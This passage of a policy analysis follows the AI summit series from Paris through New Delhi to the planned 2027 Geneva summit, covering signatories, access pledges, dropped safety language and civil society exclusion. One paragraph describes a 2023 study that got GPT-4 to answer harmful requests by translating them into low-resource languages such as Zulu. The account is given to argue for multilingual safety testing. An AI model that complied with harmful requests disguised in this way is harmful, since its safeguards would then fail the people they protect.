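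By late 2026 Current AI had shown some early products. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI and its partners built one of them, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, in seven weeks. Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, a multilingual model. Its developers, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, published its training data and methods so that anyone can build on it. The chatbot is part of a twelve-month project to assemble a complete AI product from open-source components. The project has since announced a second early version in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*.

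The other product is closer to what the signatories promised on digital divides. Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, developed a prototype device that answers spoken questions in more than 22 languages, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*. It works without an internet connection, which would be valuable in Africa, where most people are still offline. But it is still a prototype, and it will widen access only if someone pays to make and distribute it at a price poor users can afford.

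The founders also had different ideas about who should benefit from the money. President Emmanuel Macron said that Current AI would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". Tisné saw a common interest among all countries other than the United States and China. Open datasets and models can serve both aims, but grant money is limited, and a dataset of French medical records would be of little use to a clinic in Nigeria.

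### Complaints from two sides

Many safety researchers thought the Paris summit had neglected safety, the subject the series was started to address. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, both called the summit a missed opportunity. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth also reported, in *AI Action Summit*, that discussion of AI's risks had been sidelined.

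The statement largely supports them. In its three-sentence paragraph on safety, governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments from them, and promise to keep working on information integrity and transparency. The paragraph does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Ministers in Seoul had aimed to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before Paris, but the statement contains none. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley and had appeared less than two weeks earlier.

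Critics also complained that inclusion existed only in the declaration's wording. Okolo and Raji argue that countries should help to originate an agreement, and by that standard the summit's record is mixed. India met the standard because it co-chaired the summit and the governance group with France. Other Southern governments may have contributed through the group of 29 states, but those that first saw the text in February could do little more than accept or reject it.

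The organisers answered the charge that they didn't care about safety by arguing that governance includes both safety and access. They wrote in the statement that harnessing AI's benefits depends on advancing "Trust and Safety". The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that governance has to include access because poorer countries have the least computing power, talent and data. France had also set up its own institute for evaluating AI and its security ten days before the summit. These answers are reasonable, but they don't explain why the work on thresholds disappeared from the text.

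France's wish to attract investment better explains why the declaration had no paragraph on severe risks than attention to the Global South does. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France, more than 250 times Current AI's starting funds. Attention to the Global South is an unlikely reason because a paragraph on severe risks would have taken nothing away from the passages on access, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the plan for thresholds nine months earlier.

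## New Delhi, 2026, and the road to Geneva: access as the main theme

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and made wider access to AI the main theme. The organisers based the programme on three principles, or sutras: people, planet and progress. Under these they set seven working areas, or chakras. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, lists them in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) as economic development, human capital, inclusion, trust and safety, science, resilience and innovation, and democratising AI resources. The risks of AI took up most of the agenda at Bletchley but only one of the seven areas in New Delhi.

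Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of the Indian government's AI programme, IndiaAI Mission, and Anurag Deb, a policy adviser there, made the case for this choice. They argued that developing countries need computing power, data and ways to put AI to use to go from "AI takers" to "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026). This is a demanding but fair standard for judging what the summit agreed.

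### Who endorsed the declaration

News reports gave different totals for the number of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit closed. Also, two signatories are organisations, not countries: the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.

| Date in 2026 | Endorsements | Countries | New countries |
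|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 88 | 86 | |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 89 | 87 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 91 | 89 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| By March | 92 | 90 | Colombia |

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the count as 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 91, and the latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92.

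That list includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China. It also includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which suggests that the text contains little that anyone could object to.

Under the Group of 77 rule, 42 of the 90 countries (47%) are from the Global South. That is more than twice the number in Paris and a slightly higher share than at Bletchley. Adding Mexico, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are outside the group, would bring the share to just over half. Twelve signatories are African, up from eight in Paris, and ten are Latin American, up from five. Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago also signed.

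Many of these governments were new to such agreements. Eight of the twelve African signatories, including Ethiopia, Mozambique and Tanzania, were among the 118 countries that UN experts had found were taking part in none of seven leading AI initiatives. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, had endorsed the ministers' texts from Bletchley and Seoul, and South Africa, its largest economy, had signed in Paris, but neither is on the New Delhi list. The African Union Commission, which had also signed in Paris, is not on it either.

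About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The match with the UN experts' number is a coincidence. As in Paris, most of these countries had little chance to change the text at the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that EU delegations received on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The final version differs from that draft only in its list of signatories and small language corrections.

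### What governments promised on access

In the declaration, governments recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and easier to obtain, so that all countries can develop and use AI. They do not mention developing countries, the Global South or digital divides, although this was the first summit held in the South and governments in Paris had put reducing digital divides first among their priorities.

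The two most promising initiatives are the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and the Global AI Impact Commons. The charter is a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources, supporting innovation that suits local needs and strengthening each country's AI sector. The commons is a platform where countries can find and copy successful uses of AI. For example, if a health ministry in one country had a working tool for reading chest X-rays, another ministry could learn how to set up its own. This could save poorer governments from paying for failed experiments, but they would still need the computers, data and staff to run the tool.

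Both are voluntary. Access received far more space in New Delhi than at Bletchley, but in weaker language. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration, and governments "take note" of initiatives six times. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and although the summits are not UN meetings, diplomats know the convention. At Bletchley, governments had "welcomed" policies to help developing countries build capacity.

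The declaration specifies no amount of money or computing power and no deadline. Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* had made more concrete proposals for a partnership to give countries access to cloud computing and a coalition for specialised training. The IndiaAI Mission, which rents subsidised chips to start-ups and researchers in India, was another possible model, but the signatories offered other countries nothing similar.

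Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* compares the declaration with recent trade agreements between the United States and India, the United States and Indonesia, and the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur. Those agreements oblige governments to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets more strictly, without real commitments to transfer technology. India, Indonesia and Brazil are parties to both kinds of text, and where their digital trade obligations conflict with their hopes for shared AI resources, only the trade rules are binding.

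Most of the money announced in New Delhi was commercial and intended for India. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology there within two years. The conglomerate Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. Microsoft, by contrast, said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. This investment could bring India a great deal of computing power, but it does little for countries that cannot attract investors.

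At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help such countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. The amount is less than 3% of Reliance's pledge. The idea came from the same UN expert group that had counted the 118 absent countries. Contributions would be voluntary, and the signatories did not mention the fund in the declaration.

### Why the United States could sign

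Washington seems to have given no public reason for endorsing this text after refusing the one in Paris, but the changes in wording may explain it. In Paris, governments had warned against market concentration and backed both a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI at the United Nations. In New Delhi they mentioned none of these and instead stressed national sovereignty, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

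The omission of the UN probably mattered. On 12 February, a week before the leaders met, the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to two. The United States cast one of the two votes against, so praising the panel in New Delhi would have been awkward for its delegation.

The speech by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, supports this reading. He rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build their own capabilities on American technology. He argued that a country is sovereign if it owns and uses the best systems for its people, and that trying to make everything at home only delays the benefits.

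Kratsios is right that hardly any country can be self-sufficient. By Nolan's figures, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, replied to this kind of argument that governments and hospitals cannot safely depend on a supplier who could cut off their access. The worry is reasonable, although Mensch sells an alternative. Open models partly address it, because a supplier cannot switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. The New Delhi signatories praised open-source "applications", not models, and only "where appropriate".

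Britain's change of position is harder to explain from the text. Its complaints about how the Paris statement handled global governance and national security apply at least as well to the New Delhi Declaration.

Alongside the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips against Chinese competition. Nolan lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel among its members. In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). India spoke for broad access at the summit while joining a small group whose members have much more say over who gets chips. Membership may serve India well, but most of the Group of 77 does not belong to the alliance.

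### Safety under another name

The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. In a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of better understanding "potential security aspects". They do not mention biological weapons, loss of human control, the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, or the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition had appeared earlier that month.

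The evidence suggests that the Global South did not trade safety for access. Vaishnaw linked the two in his foreword to that second edition, and the founders of the Global South AI Safety Research Network also reject a choice between them. India calls its testing body the IndiaAI Safety Institute, whereas Britain and the United States, which founded the first such institutes, both dropped "safety" from the names of theirs in 2025.

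The passage on security contains one practical idea, the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practice that any government can adapt. It could help a country without its own testing institute.

AI companies also made two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first is to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. The second is to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments will work together on datasets and benchmarks for this testing, though each company can choose its own methods.

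The language promise is about safety as well as access. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to comply with 79% of the requests. Developers have improved their models since, but the experiment shows that poor coverage of a language can leave a gap in a model's safeguards that anyone can exploit, so testing in Zulu would also protect people far from South Africa.

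Still, the companies promised less than they had in Seoul, where they committed to measuring and managing the severe risks of their models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but none of it reached the official outcome. He was slightly too harsh, since IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* includes a document on AI and child safety, but the declaration does omit loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, was glad to see any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

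### Who got into the room

India recorded about 600,000 participants, against roughly 100 at Bletchley. This comparison overstates the difference, because Bletchley's figure covers delegates while India's summit included a large public exhibition. Even so, opening the event to people without an invitation was new.

Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, argue that the summit was more selective than this openness suggested. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, who praised the openness but pointed out that civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Nelson raised this at the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit also overlapped with Lunar New Year and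 the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

Alanoca and Okolo also cite a study of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. It found little room for the questions that "democratisation" raises, such as who holds power over AI and who answers for harm. The journalist Karen Hao warned at the summit that companies were coming to define terms such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" for everyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played down AI's energy use by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Alanoca and Okolo argue that such comparisons go unchallenged when no critic is present.

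The closed doors on the fourth day are the best-supported part of this criticism. Corporate influence over the declaration is harder to demonstrate, because governments had agreed the wording before the executives arrived, and it is unclear whether companies had lobbied them earlier. The "industry-led voluntary measures" in the text would suit the companies, but they also suited the US government.

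In the organisers' defence, the South Centre describes the summit as an inclusive space in which people from developing countries could put their views to world leaders on a large scale. It also notes that UN officials held a consultation on the Global Dialogue alongside the summit, which many representatives of the least developed countries could attend because they were already in New Delhi. This is a good argument for holding such meetings in the South, but it does not answer the complaint about civil society. The South Centre itself wants governments to move beyond the "symbolism" of the location and produce concrete results.

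### From New Delhi to Geneva

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It drew several thousand people from nearly twice as many countries as had endorsed the New Delhi text. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired it and were to write a summary, so governments did not have to negotiate a joint declaration. The chairs proposed to cover AI's opportunities and effects, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

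In the preparations, the Group of 77 stressed developing countries' lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills. African researchers asked for more than access. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* urged fair wages and safe conditions for the people who produce AI's data, action against child labour in mining minerals for AI hardware, and a fair share of the resulting wealth. Governments had left data workers out of the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi.

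The preparations also showed a disagreement about what inclusion means. The Group of 77 wanted governments to remain at the centre of the Dialogue. Speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty mostly rich democracies, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said it wanted companies, researchers and campaigners to have a real part in it, La Télé reported. A forum where each state has an equal voice gives Mozambique as much standing as France, but it can leave out Mozambican journalists and trade unions. Opening the forum to everyone lets them in, along with companies that can afford to send far more people. Kenya belongs to both groups, so the division is not simply between North and South.

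Switzerland will face the same choice at the Geneva summit in June 2027. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two equal priorities are prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. "Safe" is thus back in the official language, though the Swiss Federal Office of Communications has not named particular risks. Rösti said Switzerland would emphasise the participation of developing countries, among other questions. In October, Swiss President Guy Parmelin called India a key partner for the summit and backed fair access to AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

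The Swiss plans for Geneva already address some of the criticism of New Delhi. Rösti's department leads the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates them. The preparations include consultations open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on its agenda or political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The June dates avoid Ramadan and Lunar New Year.

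It is difficult to check whether the New Delhi promises are being kept, because governments set no measurable targets. The official outcomes are mostly principles, frameworks and guidance notes. In May the South Centre still described the work of carrying them out as "ongoing". Companies can report progress on their two commitments through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, but this reporting is voluntary too.

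The South Centre wants the Geneva summit to review what the earlier summits achieved and to set aside money so that developing countries can take part properly. Alanoca and Okolo ask for similar help, since Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and many visitors will need a visa. In its August 2026 announcements, Switzerland mentioned neither a review nor travel support.
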